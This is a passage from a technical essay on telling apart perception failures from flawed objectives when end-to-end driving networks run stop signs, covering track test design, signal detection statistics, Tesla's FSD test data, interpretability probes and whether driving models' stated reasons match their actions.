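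Removing the cameras as well gives a fairer comparison. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) made this comparison on a driving model that also writes out its reasoning. On 120 clips of moderate-speed driving on curving roads, removing the car's motion history changed the planned speed roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The ratio was about twelve on 120 clips of unusual events such as work zones and dense pedestrian traffic. The cameras had much more influence on steering. A network like this could follow a bend well by camera and still fail to brake for a sign at the end of it. Neither set of clips was chosen for stop signs, though, so any claim about how the model behaves at one is an extrapolation.

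Easy tests have made the shortcut look better than it is. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), a planner with no camera input could achieve competitive scores on nuScenes, which contains many straightforward drives. A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, removed scenes in which holding a constant velocity was nearly good enough, and planners that used only ego status were no longer competitive. VAD still relied heavily on its speed input on NAVSIM, where its score fell from 81.2 to 51.5 when Tang and colleagues set that input to zero.

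Other shortcuts involve objects in the scene. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed detected objects one at a time from the input to a trained planner, SparseDrive, and measured how far its planned path moved. On average, road users that could physically affect the car moved the path 9.5 times as much as those that couldn't, but in some frames an irrelevant object moved it as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the usual error scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

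Guo and colleagues reached a conclusion much like Armstrong and Mindermann's. If a misleading cue accompanies the right action everywhere in the training data, no statistic of that data can distinguish it from a true cause. They therefore add an assumption that doesn't come from the data, which is that an object is relevant if it is in or near the car's path or could soon collide with it. This works for vehicles and pedestrians but not for traffic signs. A roadside stop sign is static and out of the car's way, so a planner that braked for it would be judged to rely on an irrelevant object. An auditor would also need an assumption about which objects are legally relevant.

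Most remedies change the training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several, including randomly withholding the car's past motion and adding reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulation. Reinforcement learning has some theoretical support. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a policy can eventually recover the expert's behaviour if it learns from the results of its own actions, whereas methods that learn only from fixed recordings come to rely on misleading cues.

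### Does the network have an objective at all?

A sceptic could object that an end-to-end network has no objective, only behaviour. No part of it has to correspond to V, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that many different values would fit its behaviour. Codevilla and colleagues provide some support for this view. They trained two networks with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. One collided with other vehicles more often, while the other often stopped, even when nothing threatened it. Both had the same training objective, but an observer would have thought one far more cautious.

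However, "objective" here means what the makers built or trained the system to prefer, and much of the evidence for it lies outside the network. The list of rewards that Sisask and colleagues used has no penalty for crossing a stop line, so anyone who read it could have predicted rolling stops before the policy had driven anywhere. For a network that learned by imitation, the demonstrations provide similar evidence, though it's harder to interpret.

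The sceptic's argument also depends on what "behaviour" covers. If it means everything the network would do in every possible scene, then describing it in terms of p and V adds no facts. But nobody has such a record. An investigator has seen the car roll through a few junctions and needs to predict when it will do so again. If a car stops for crossing traffic at a hundred junctions and rolls through the empty ones even when the signs are clean, a low V summarises its driving well. This is true even if no number in the network represents V. If the car's stops follow no such pattern, the summary is useless and the sceptic is right about that car.

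This answer is harder to apply when training caused the perception failure. The network never learned to read the sign, so it is unclear whether it would stop if it had read it. An engineer could teach it to detect the sign, but the extra training might also change how it drives, so the test would be on a different network. The most accurate diagnosis for such a car is that the network lacks a representation of the sign because its demonstrators ignored it.

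## Which track and simulator tests can tell the two apart?

On a test track, an engineer can change one thing about a junction at a time and measure how the car's speed responds. The useful things to change at a stop sign are whether the sign is there, whether the cameras have a clear view of it, and whether anyone is using the crossing road.

### A test with three factors

Suppose an engineer sends a car towards a plain crossroads on a private track at 30 mph, with the driving system switched on. The stop sign stands on a removable post. An artificial branch on a stand can hide most of the sign, and a foam dummy car on a motorised platform can cross from the left. The sign, branch and dummy car can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. Two of these have the branch but no sign, to test whether the car slows down for the branch itself.

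Everything else has to stay the same. The engineer leaves out the painted stop line, which would be a second cue to stop, and checks that the car's map has no stop sign there. Some cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, so the car has to clear the junction completely between runs. The runs should be in random order so that low sun doesn't affect all the runs of one kind.

The table shows the speed pattern to expect from each cause. The last column describes a car that stops wherever the road looks like a crossroads, whether or not there is a stop sign.

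| Runs | Bad objective (reads the sign, prefers to roll) | Perception failure (misses the hidden sign, would stop for it) | Reacts to the junction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign, empty road | Slows early, rolls through at about 5 mph | Slows early, full stop | Full stop |
| Clear sign, crossing car | Slows early, full stop | Slows early, full stop | Full stop |
| Hidden sign, empty road | Same roll as with a clear sign | Stays near 30 mph | Full stop |
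| Hidden sign, crossing car | Slows early, full stop | Stays near 30 mph, then brakes late and hard | Full stop |
| No sign, empty road | Stays near 30 mph | Stays near 30 mph | Full stop |
| No sign, crossing car | Brakes late, if a collision looks likely | Brakes late, if a collision looks likely | Full stop |

The first two columns show cars A and B from the decision model, with speeds instead of probabilities. The hidden-sign runs separate them because a car with a bad objective drives as if the sign were clear, while a car that misses the sign drives as if there were no sign.

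The no-sign runs are needed because of the last column. A car that stops at anything resembling a crossroads will stop at every sign on the track, even the hidden ones. An engineer who tested it only with signs would conclude that it reads them very well, but it might then drive past a stop sign at a factory gate on an otherwise open road. The no-sign runs also give a baseline for the car that rolls. Slowing from 30 to 5 mph is evidence that the car read the sign only if it slows less without one.

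The engineer can learn more by covering the sign in steps, say a quarter, a half and three quarters. A perception failure should appear at some point and become more frequent as the branch covers more of the sign. If the objective causes the roll, it should look much the same until the sign is almost completely covered, and then the car should go through faster.

### How much does the sign matter to the car?

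Real cars won't follow the table in every run, so the engineer needs a way to summarise stop rates. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people can tell a faint signal from noise, provides one. If H is the share of runs with a sign in which the car stops, and F is the share of runs without a sign in which it stops, the sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal distribution below which a share p of values fall, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

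Two cars that both stop at half of the signs can have very different sensitivities. If the first almost never stops without a sign (F = 0.001), its sensitivity is about 3.1 (0 + 3.09). If the second also stops in a fifth of the no-sign runs (F = 0.20), its sensitivity is about 0.84 (0 + 0.84). The cars would have the same violation count, even though the sign has a much stronger effect on the first car.

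To find out why the first car drives through the other half of the signs, the engineer has to calculate its sensitivity separately for clear and hidden signs. If it stops half the time in both cases, its sensitivity is 3.1 in both, and the branch isn't the problem. A car with the same F that stops at 99% of clear signs and 10% of hidden ones has a sensitivity of 5.4 for clear signs and 1.8 for hidden ones, a drop we would expect from a perception failure.

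Two existing experiments give a feel for the numbers. If we treat AutoVLA's stop rate in the experiment by Luo and colleagues as H, and its rate of unnecessary braking as F, the training raised its sensitivity from about 0.2 to 3.1. Before the training, then, the sign made almost no difference to the model. (The match is loose, because "stopping before the line" and "braking unnecessarily" are not quite the same response.)

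In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) ran simulator tests similar to no-sign runs. They trained a planner to obey 34 kinds of traffic sign, then repeated 580 test drives with each sign's identity deleted from the planner's input. Compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9% overall, from 98.8% to 18.8% for speed signs, and from 98.2% to 50.9% for signs that restrict the route. The planner obeyed both groups about equally well when it could read the signs, but it also complied with half of the route restrictions without knowing what the signs were. Its sensitivity is therefore about 2.1 for route restrictions, compared with about 3.1 for speed signs. At crosswalks it complied every time with or without the sign's identity, so its sensitivity there is zero. The researchers attribute this compliance to the road markings and visible pedestrians.

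*RedLight-VLA* (2026) uses two traffic-light measures that are close to the formula's inputs, H and F. Red-light overshoot is how often the planned path crosses the stop line when the recorded driver stayed behind it. Green-light false stop is how often the planned speed falls below 1 m/s when the recorded driver went ahead. H is 1 minus the overshoot rate, and F is the false-stop rate.

If the car never stops in 100 no-sign runs, F is zero and the formula gives an infinite sensitivity. A common correction adds half a stop to the count and one run to the total, making F 0.5 ÷ 101, or about 0.005. With H at 0.5, the sensitivity is then 2.6. Reaching 3.1 would take about 500 no-sign runs without a stop.

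The more serious limit is that sensitivity measures the whole system from the camera to the brakes. A car that sees every sign but ignores them all stops equally often with and without one, so H equals F and it scores zero, the same as a car with its cameras covered. Sometimes the engineer can solve this by counting a different response. The car that always rolls through stop signs at 5 mph scores zero on full stops, but if it slows below 10 mph in 98% of runs with a sign and 2% of runs without, it scores 4.1 on slowing. If the sign doesn't change how the car drives, no response will work, and the engineer has to intervene in the software.

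### Giving the planner the true scene

One way to interfere is perception substitution. The engineer replaces the output of perception with a correct description of the scene and repeats the run. If the car now stops, it was missing information. If it still rolls through, the planner permits the roll, whatever perception was doing before. (A car with both faults would also still roll, so this result doesn't show that perception was working.)

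Anyone with access to a modular system's software can easily add a stop sign to the list of objects that the planner receives. In an end-to-end network, nobody knows which of the thousands of unlabelled numbers to change, or what values to give them, to represent a stop sign 40 metres ahead.

A test that gives a planner the true scene can still mislead, because that scene contains only what its designers thought to include. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) rebuilds PlanT, a planner for the CARLA simulator that works from exact object positions instead of camera images. The paper reports that the original PlanT failed to respect stop signs. PlanT's list of objects had no entry for stop signs, so this failure isn't clear evidence of a bad objective. Its designers had little reason to add one, because the benchmark at the time let cars ignore stop signs.

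Comparing different planners doesn't help much either. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, PlanT 2.0 successfully completed 83.8% of the scenarios, and the best sensor-based planner in the comparison completed 69.1%. Much of that gap must have come from how the planners learned to drive rather than from imperfect perception, because *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) soon reported a sensor-based planner with an overall driving score of 95 on the same routes, above PlanT 2.0's 92.4.

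A cleaner experiment keeps the planner and changes only its input. *Privileged to Predicted* (2023) took a planner that had learned to drive with the true scene and replaced its true map of the road and lane lines with a predicted one. Without retraining, the planner drove almost as well as before. But the other inputs stayed true, including the zones where the car had to stop, so the result applies to road layout and not to signs.

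Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the true scene includes things no sensor could have seen. They studied an expert program that teaches a sensor-based network to drive. The expert braked for hidden road users, and the network could not learn why. When they limited the expert to what the network's sensors could show, for example by leaving out traffic lights outside the camera view, the network's driving score on one benchmark rose from 22.5 to 34.1. For diagnosis, it would make sense to substitute two versions of the scene, one complete and one with only the objects visible to the cameras. If the car stops only with the complete version, the sign was out of the cameras' sight, so no network could have read it.

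Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, came closest to substitution in end-to-end planners. They first checked what two planners had detected before crashing in NeuroNCAP, which rebuilds recorded street scenes and puts another vehicle in the car's way. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive in 95.8%.

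In those percentages, a vehicle counted as detected if the planner found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, so detection could still have dropped out at a critical moment. DiffusionDrive also detected the vehicle in 93% of all test drives, so a high share among the crashes was to be expected. The conclusion still holds up fairly well, because retraining only the planning part, with perception frozen, cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 37.5% to 19.2%.

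Seyam and colleagues then copied each planner's own planning part and placed a small trained adapter in front of it. The adapter takes the true positions of vehicles and lanes and produces the kind of unlabelled numbers that the planning part expects. Its training minimised

‖A(b) − c‖²

together with a similar term for the planned path, where b is the true scene, A(b) is the adapter's output, and c is what the planner's own perception had produced for that scene.

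The copy was good enough for its intended purpose of generating dangerous training scenes efficiently, but it would be a weak diagnostic tool. On recorded drives, it reproduced only 57% of SparseDrive's collisions and 54% of DiffusionDrive's. If the copy avoids a crash that the original system had, perception may have caused that crash, or the adapter may be inaccurate. The adapter also learns to match perception's output, including its mistakes, so if perception consistently missed stop signs, a perfectly trained adapter would miss them too. In any case, the adapter's inputs don't include signs or signals.

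An engineer can also leave the network alone and apply the true facts to its output. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Is Not Steering* on Drive-JEPA, which proposes 32 paths and drives the one it scores highest. Their program removed any path that contradicted a list of facts, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light, and let the planner choose among the rest. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the driving score was 3.6 points higher than in a control that altered the same frames without using facts, and the 95% interval excluded zero. With facts from a vision-language model, which missed about a third of the red lights in real images, the margin was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

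When this filter fixes a violation, the planner had already proposed an acceptable path but ranked another higher. The fix shows that the planner could plan a stop, but not whether it ranked the other path higher because it hadn't detected the light.

Outsiders can't try any of this on a car like Tesla's. The closest they can get is the clear-sign condition on the track, which uses a large, clean, well-lit and unobstructed sign to make it unmistakable in the camera image.

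### What do driving benchmarks record?

Closed-loop benchmarks could run the three-factor test thousands of times, but the common ones were designed to rank planners. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed times an infraction score, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every violation. If running a stop sign multiplied the infraction score by 0.8, a car that finished the route but ran one stop sign would get 80, the same as a car that obeyed every sign but got stuck after 80% of the route.

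Some studies report each type of violation separately. Nguyen and colleagues count red-light and stop-sign infractions per 100 km. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) separates them only partly. Its rate adds collisions with other road users, red-light violations and stop-sign violations, then divides by the number of routes, so a change in the rate could come from any of the three.

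The second version of NAVSIM, which scores planned paths against recorded drives, covers traffic lights, collisions, leaving the road and driving against traffic, but not stop signs. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) adds stop-sign compliance as another multiplier, along with yielding at crosswalks and obeying people who direct traffic. Smirnova and colleagues explain that such gaps are common because simulators built from recorded drives often have no record of where the signs were.

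An overall score can also be a poor guide to rule-following. Across nine planners, Smirnova and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation (−0.20) between driving score and the share of test drives in which the planner obeyed the sign and reached its destination. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) reports that NAVSIM's scoring ranked a deliberately blind policy highest because it did not penalize a failure that also occurred in the reference drive.

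*TrafficSignBench* removes perception from the test by giving planners the sign information directly. Standard planners both obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. CaRL, a standard planner trained with rewards for completing routes, reached its destination more often than the others but had the lowest rate of doing both, which is about what we would expect from a bad objective.

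But the standard planners had no explicit access to the rules, and one of them is a car-following formula with no term for signs. A low score therefore can't distinguish a planner that understood a sign and disobeyed it from one that couldn't use the information. The version that Smirnova and colleagues trained on sign-obeying examples reached 72.3%. In most of its remaining failures, it obeyed the sign but didn't reach its destination, which happened in 24.7% of drives, while it broke the sign's rule in only 3.4%.

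### Changing one object in a real scene

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested PlanT 2.0, a planner that had learned to drive around roadworks, by making single edits to the scene. When they removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, the planner no longer reacted. When they moved the whole obstacle to the opposite lane, the car still swerved. These edits showed that the planner had learned a fixed manoeuvre triggered by cones, which its scores on ordinary roadworks had not revealed.

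Such edits are easy when the input is a list of objects. With camera images, the engineer has to produce convincing images of the same street without the sign, from every position the car might reach. Several simulators can now render a street from these changing positions. *Lao Siji* (2026) uses three of them, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, which rebuild real scenes from recordings and render them along the path that the tested system chooses. Luo and colleagues have shown that signs can be edited too, by adding stop signs to rebuilt junctions.

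Comparing runs through a rebuilt junction with and without the sign would be stronger than comparing two real junctions, which differ in many other ways. Removing the sign can leave a smudge or a stray shadow, and the car might respond to that. As a control, the engineer should also remove something irrelevant of about the same size, such as a litter bin, and check that the car's speed doesn't change.

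Seyam and colleagues needed about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor to generate 5.4 seconds of video for six cameras. At that rate, 100 clips for each of the eight combinations would take about 1,120 hours. The clips would also be fixed recordings, so if the car braked early, the video would still show it approaching the junction at the original speed.

### From the simulator to the road

A network may miss an object in simulation only because of how the simulator renders it. If a rendered stop sign is slightly blurred, a network that recognizes real signs well may miss it, and the engineer would record a perception failure that doesn't occur on the road. Similarly, Seyam and colleagues checked their adapter only on real images because synthetic images might shift the planner's internal numbers.

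Other traffic can be unrealistic too. *DriveE2E* (2025) recreates 15 real junctions in CARLA with 800 recorded traffic scenarios. It acknowledges that its graphics have limited fidelity and that the other vehicles replay their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In the busy-road runs, a replayed driver won't brake or wave the car through, so creeping cautiously past the line could end in a crash that a real driver would have avoided.

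Tests with realistic images can also give conflicting results. When Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on scenes in the style of a test called Challenger, its collision rate on Challenger fell from 1.67% to 0.63%, but its rate on NeuroNCAP stayed at about 38%. Challenger plays fixed video, whereas in NeuroNCAP the planner's actions change what it encounters next.

Simulation is therefore probably better at exposing bad objectives than perception failures. If a car rolls past clear simulated signs but stops when a simulated car is crossing, blurred graphics are an unlikely explanation. If it fails only at half-hidden simulated signs, the failure needs to be checked at a real junction. The engineer can repeat a few runs on the track and compare the speed traces. A track is unrealistic in other ways, such as having no houses or parked cars, but the light reaching the camera is real.

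### What Tesla's fixed routes leave unexplained

The largest published set of structured tests on FSD is Study 7 in Tesla's European filing. Between June and November 2025, safety drivers took cars on 611 trips along fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Tesla divided each route into encounters with particular road features and counted over 230,000 of these as scenario tests. It says that FSD had not been trained on the routes and that no safety-critical event occurred.

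The car passed a test if it handled the encounter without the safety driver taking over. It failed 846 of 34,024 tests at traffic lights (a 97.5% pass rate) and 191 of 2,707 at stop signs (92.9%). Of the 24 types of encounter, only keeping out of bus lanes had a lower pass rate than stop signs.

Tesla gives no causes for the 191 failures. The car may have missed the sign, started to roll, stopped in the wrong place or pulled out in front of someone, or a nervous driver may have taken over when nothing was wrong. The passes are also ambiguous. Tesla's criteria require a complete stop, but the score depends on whether the driver intervened. A slow roll becomes obvious only as the car crosses the line, when intervening would prevent little, so some drivers may have let it go.

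The study also has no runs with the signs removed. If every pass was a full stop, H is 0.929. The cars' sensitivity would then be 4.6 if they almost never stopped at similar junctions without a sign (F = 0.001), but 1.5 if they stopped at half of them. The study has no evidence for choosing between these figures. A regulator running its own track tests, such as RDW, could easily take the sign down for some of the runs.

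Separate results for each sign would also help tell the two apart. In one block of Tesla's daytime results, apparently from a single city, the car failed 69 of 582 stop-sign tests. The same block has 97 bridges and 97 motorway entries, which suggests 97 trips along a route with six stop signs. If the failures were spread evenly, the car failed at each sign on about 12% of trips, as it might if it tended to roll through stop signs in general. If they all happened at one sign, the car failed there on 71% of trips, and the engineer should check for a branch blocking the sign or a bad map entry. In another block, the car failed only 12 of 855 stop-sign tests, so location evidently matters.

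### How many runs are enough?

A car that completes 300 runs without a violation could still have a violation rate of up to about 1%. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a car passes all n tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. In Study 7, the car yielded to trams 1,181 times without a failure, which limits the failure rate to about 0.25%. In one block of rainy runs, it passed all 16 stop-sign tests, which is still compatible with a failure rate of 17%. Tesla says it used the exact binomial method for its confidence intervals, but the printed figures match the Wilson interval, a common approximation that is slightly more favourable when every test is a pass.

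The rule assumes that the runs are independent and sample the situations the engineer cares about. Three hundred clean passes at one sign set a limit only for that sign, in that weather, with that software version. The 582 tests in Tesla's daytime block probably cover only six signs, so they are much weaker evidence about stop signs in general than 582 independent tests would be. A software update partway through restarts the count unless the engineer can show that it didn't affect how the car behaves at signs.

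Diagnosing a frequent violation takes far fewer runs. If a car rolls past a clear, well-lit sign ten times out of ten, its true rate of rolling there is at least 74% at 95% confidence, and the engineer can stop checking whether branches hid the sign. But if a car runs only one sign in 200, the engineer needs about 1,000 runs in each condition to collect five violations to compare, or 8,000 for the full test. At two minutes a run, the full test takes more than 260 hours on the track.

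## Can the network's internal signals or stated reasons show the cause?

A maker that has the network and a recording of a violation can run the recording through the network and examine the numbers it computes between the camera image and the planned path. These numbers can show whether the network had information about a stop sign. To find out whether that information affected the planned speed, the maker has to change the numbers and check whether the speed changes too.

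### What a probe detects

A probe is a small classifier that reads one fact from a network's internal activity. To build one for stop signs, an engineer runs the network on several thousand recorded junctions, saves the numbers h from one of its layers, and labels each junction by whether a stop sign applies to the car. The simplest probe learns a weight for each number and estimates the probability that a sign applies as

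p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The driving network itself doesn't change. If the probe is right at junctions it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about the sign.

If the car braked at every junction with a sign and nowhere else, the probe may learn to detect that the car is about to brake rather than that a sign applies. The engineer therefore needs some junctions where the driver rolled past the sign and others where the driver braked for a different reason. The engineer also needs signs that face a side road, or the probe may learn to detect any sign in view rather than only signs that apply to the car.

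Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the policy uses the information. Suppose a layer has just two numbers, where h₁ is 1 if a stop sign applies and h₂ is 1 if a car is crossing, and the planned speed in mph is

v = 30 − 30h₂

A probe can detect the stop sign from h₁ without error, yet the car will pass every stop sign at 30 mph unless someone is crossing.

A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. A larger probe might find it, but a large enough probe can learn to recognise signs by itself, and its success is then weaker evidence about the driving network.

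### Changing the signal

To test whether the policy uses the signal, the engineer can add a multiple of the probe's weights to the layer and let the network compute the rest as usual:

h′ = h + αw

Adding α times the probe's weight vector w to the network's activations raises the probe's weighted sum by α‖w‖². Raising the probe's reading from 0.02 to 0.98 requires increasing the sum by 2 × ln 49, or about 7.8. A negative α removes the signal. The engineer then compares the planned speeds.

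| Probe reading during the violation | Effect of changing the signal | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | Adding it produces a full stop | Perception failure |
| Sign applies | Removing it makes the car go faster, strengthening it doesn't produce a stop | Bad objective |
| No sign | Adding it produces a roll | Both faults |
| Sign applies | None | The policy ignores the sign, or uses a different signal from the one the probe reads |
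| No sign | None | Undecided, perhaps because training never taught the network to use the sign |

The last two rows are the weakest. If the planned speed depends on another weighted sum, u·h, the intervention changes that sum by α(u·w), which can be zero no matter how accurate the probe is. A large α can instead produce activity that never occurs in normal driving, and the car may brake in response to that activity.

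Two checks help. Removing the signal should make the car drive through a junction where it normally stops. Adding a random change of the same size should have much less effect than adding the sign.

### Experiments on driving networks

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this kind of intervention in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, but for other vehicles rather than signs. They tested an imitation policy, a reinforcement learning policy, and the published prediction model SMART. None of the three uses camera images. The probes estimated which of 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, another vehicle would soon occupy.

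The researchers then altered the internal signal for one vehicle. In some scenes they moved its predicted position into the car's path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction. The car's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART. This is decent evidence that the predictions affect planning. But the researchers read the plan with a second probe at a later layer, so they measured another internal signal rather than the path the car would have driven.

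Their probes also showed when information appeared in the network. In the imitation policy, the signal for nearby vehicles became clearly concentrated around the car only in the last second before a collision. A stop-sign probe could be used the same way. If its reading rises only ten metres before the stop line, the network detected the sign too late, even though a reading taken at the line would show a successful detection.

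In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues describe the experiment closest to our question. They built a small planner that takes in one front camera image, the car's past motion and its route. The planner proposes 50 five-second paths and selects the one it scores best.

Instead of training a probe for a fact chosen in advance, they used a sparse autoencoder. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains, and this method tries to separate them. It learns a list of features and describes each state of the layer with only a few of them, minimising

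‖x − D(E(x))‖²

where x is the layer's activity, E picks the features and D rebuilds the activity from them. Here E used at most 24 of 384 features at a time. Nobody labels the features beforehand, so the researchers have to work out what each one responds to.

To do that, they used an image generator to edit the camera images, turning 193 green lights red and adding 46 stop signs and 145 pedestrians, while keeping past motion and route fixed. In one example, a red light changed the planned path from driving through the junction to a full stop. In another, an added stop sign shortened the path, but in a third, a clearly visible stop sign shortened it only slightly.

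Separately, the researchers turned up individual features and measured how much more the planner braked. If a feature that responds to stop signs also helps make the car stop, its response to an edit should correlate with its effect on braking. Across the three kinds of edit, the two effects had the same direction in 61% of the interventions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounts for about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking.

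One feature did increase braking in every scene tested. But a feature can make the car brake without having anything to do with signs. The paper's most impressive figure is 98.3% accuracy in recovering the car's intended direction from groups of features. This is also little evidence about perception, because the planner receives that direction as an input. About two thirds of the variation in the features came from the route and past motion alone.

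The edited images are therefore better evidence than the features. They show that a stop sign can change this planner's path, while the features only faintly indicate how. But in one failed case, the generator added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. All of the tests were also open-loop, so they didn't show how the planner would handle the results of its own braking.

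### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of a camera image that supposedly influenced the network's output most. One common method calculates how much the planned speed would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a car has driven through a stop sign and the map highlights the sign, this does not prove that the network recognised the sign and planned to drive through anyway.

If a saliency map is accurate, a highlighted stop sign suggests that the network detected the sign. But the network can respond to a red octagon without having worked out that the sign applies to the car's lane. A sign that isn't highlighted is even less informative, because the network may have missed it or detected it and ignored it.

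The map may also misrepresent the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) separates an explanation's plausibility to people from its faithfulness to what the model computes. One measure of faithfulness, called infidelity, is the average over many changes I to the image of

(I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

where x is the image, φ is the map's value for each pixel, and f is the output, here the planned speed. Suppose the map attributes 20 mph of slowing to the sign. Removing the sign should then raise the planned speed by 20 mph. If it rises by only 2, the squared error is 18², or 324, however convincing the map looked.

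In tests on general image models, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that neither a map's plausibility nor the model's resistance to misleading cues showed whether the map was faithful. It adds that even a faithful map would not prove that a model relies on the intended evidence.

To check a heat map, an engineer has to cover the sign and rerun the planner, and the result is more useful than the map itself. Heat maps are still a quick way to decide what to edit. If the map highlights the painted line but not the sign, the engineer should remove the line first.

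### A red light on the driver's screen

Many cars draw the lights, signs and vehicles around them on a screen. In an end-to-end system, such a drawing can be a side output, also called an auxiliary output, computed from the same internal activity h as the path:

drawing = g(h), path = f(h)

Changing g changes the drawing but not the path. The two branches can also use different parts of h, so g may correctly detect a red light from numbers that f doesn't use. If a separate network produces the drawing, the drawing and the path don't even share h. Gagvani and colleagues make the same point about auxiliary outputs in general.

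How much a correctly drawn light tells us depends on how often the drawing and the planner disagree. Suppose a car has run a red light, and an investigator considers a bad objective and a perception failure equally likely. If the objective was at fault, the screen would show the light correctly 95% of the time. In a modular system, where the screen and the planner use the same list of objects, the screen might be right in only 5% of perception failures. A correct drawing then raises the probability of a bad objective to

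0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%

With separate branches, the screen might be right in half of the cases where the planner's information was wrong. The same drawing then raises the probability to only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%.

An incorrect drawing has the same limitation. The display may apply its own confidence threshold or show an object late, so a light missing from the display is only moderate evidence that the planner had no information about it.

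A maker can estimate how often the planner disagrees with the drawing by collecting moments from recorded drives when a traffic light was drawn in the wrong colour. If the planned path usually followed the real light, the planner had information that the drawing lacked. If it usually followed the drawn light, the planner and the drawing probably share the same reading. This test applies to any design, including Tesla's side outputs.

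### Driving models that state their reasons

Some recent models, called vision-language-action models, generate a short explanation before they output a path. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, introduced in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the explanation includes a driving decision and its causes. At an all-way stop, for example, the generated explanation was that the car was stopping because of the stop sign and oncoming traffic, and had to yield to a black SUV and a white pickup.

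To teach the model to give reasons, NVIDIA used 700,000 video segments with matching explanations. Annotators or language models such as GPT-5 looked at what the car did and wrote why, citing only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. They had to pick the decision from a fixed list, which includes stopping for a sign, defined as slowing down to the line and holding there, but not rolling through one. Human annotators also excluded clips of illegal driving. If a rolling stop got into the training data anyway, it was probably labeled as a stop, a yield or no decision. A model trained on such labels could write that it is stopping for the sign while planning to roll through it.

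Reinforcement learning then rewards agreement between the explanation and the planned path. A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the intention stated in the explanation. The reward is 1 if both speed and direction match and 0 otherwise. Other rewards cover the quality of the path and the quality of the explanation, which a large reasoning model grades from 0 to 5.

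The agreement reward doesn't require the explanation to cause the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of an Alpamayo model that generates the path has access to the images, past motion and the explanation. The explanation and path could therefore agree every time because both follow from the images.

Training with explanations improved the predicted paths. In difficult scenes, the average error over six seconds, counting only the best of six predictions, was 0.994 metres for a model trained on paths alone and 0.868 metres for one also trained on explanations. But the paths could have improved even if the finished model didn't use its own explanations, since training it to write them may have helped it pick up more detail from the images.

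### Does the car do what it wrote?

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026), a study from Uber, used the CARLA simulator to compare the words and actions of Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, and ORION, which has a different design. At 10 to 20 metres from a stop sign, Alpamayo-1.5 mentioned the sign 99.4% of the time, and its stated intention matched its action 100% of the time. For ORION, the figures were 83.8% and 74%.

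These agreement rates come from a lenient rule that counts a match if the words and the action could plausibly describe the same change in speed. At speeds of 2 to 4 metres per second (about 4.5 to 9 mph), the two Alpamayo models held a steady speed in all but one of 4,542 cases, whether the text called for accelerating or slowing down. Many rolling stops happen in this range, so a high agreement rate is a poor guide to whether a car that outputs "stop" would actually stop.

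*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and planned directions in recorded drives. When AutoVLA's stated direction was left or right, its planned path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. This comparison may understate how well Alpamayo's explanations match its paths, because some of them describe small moves within a lane. On a road that bends right, a car that moves slightly left within its lane can still end up to the right of where it started.

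### Does the stated reason cause the action?

The direct test is to replace the explanation, keep the images and past motion the same, and see whether the path changes. Both teams ran this test and found that agreement between the explanation and the path did not reliably show that the explanation caused the path.

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber inserted into ORION an explanation that the model had written while braking. This shortened the planned distance at 81.9% of time steps. The same words in random order shortened it at 81.4% of steps. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it at 90.4% of steps, and by nearly twice as much on average. The text clearly affects ORION's path, but its meaning doesn't seem to matter.

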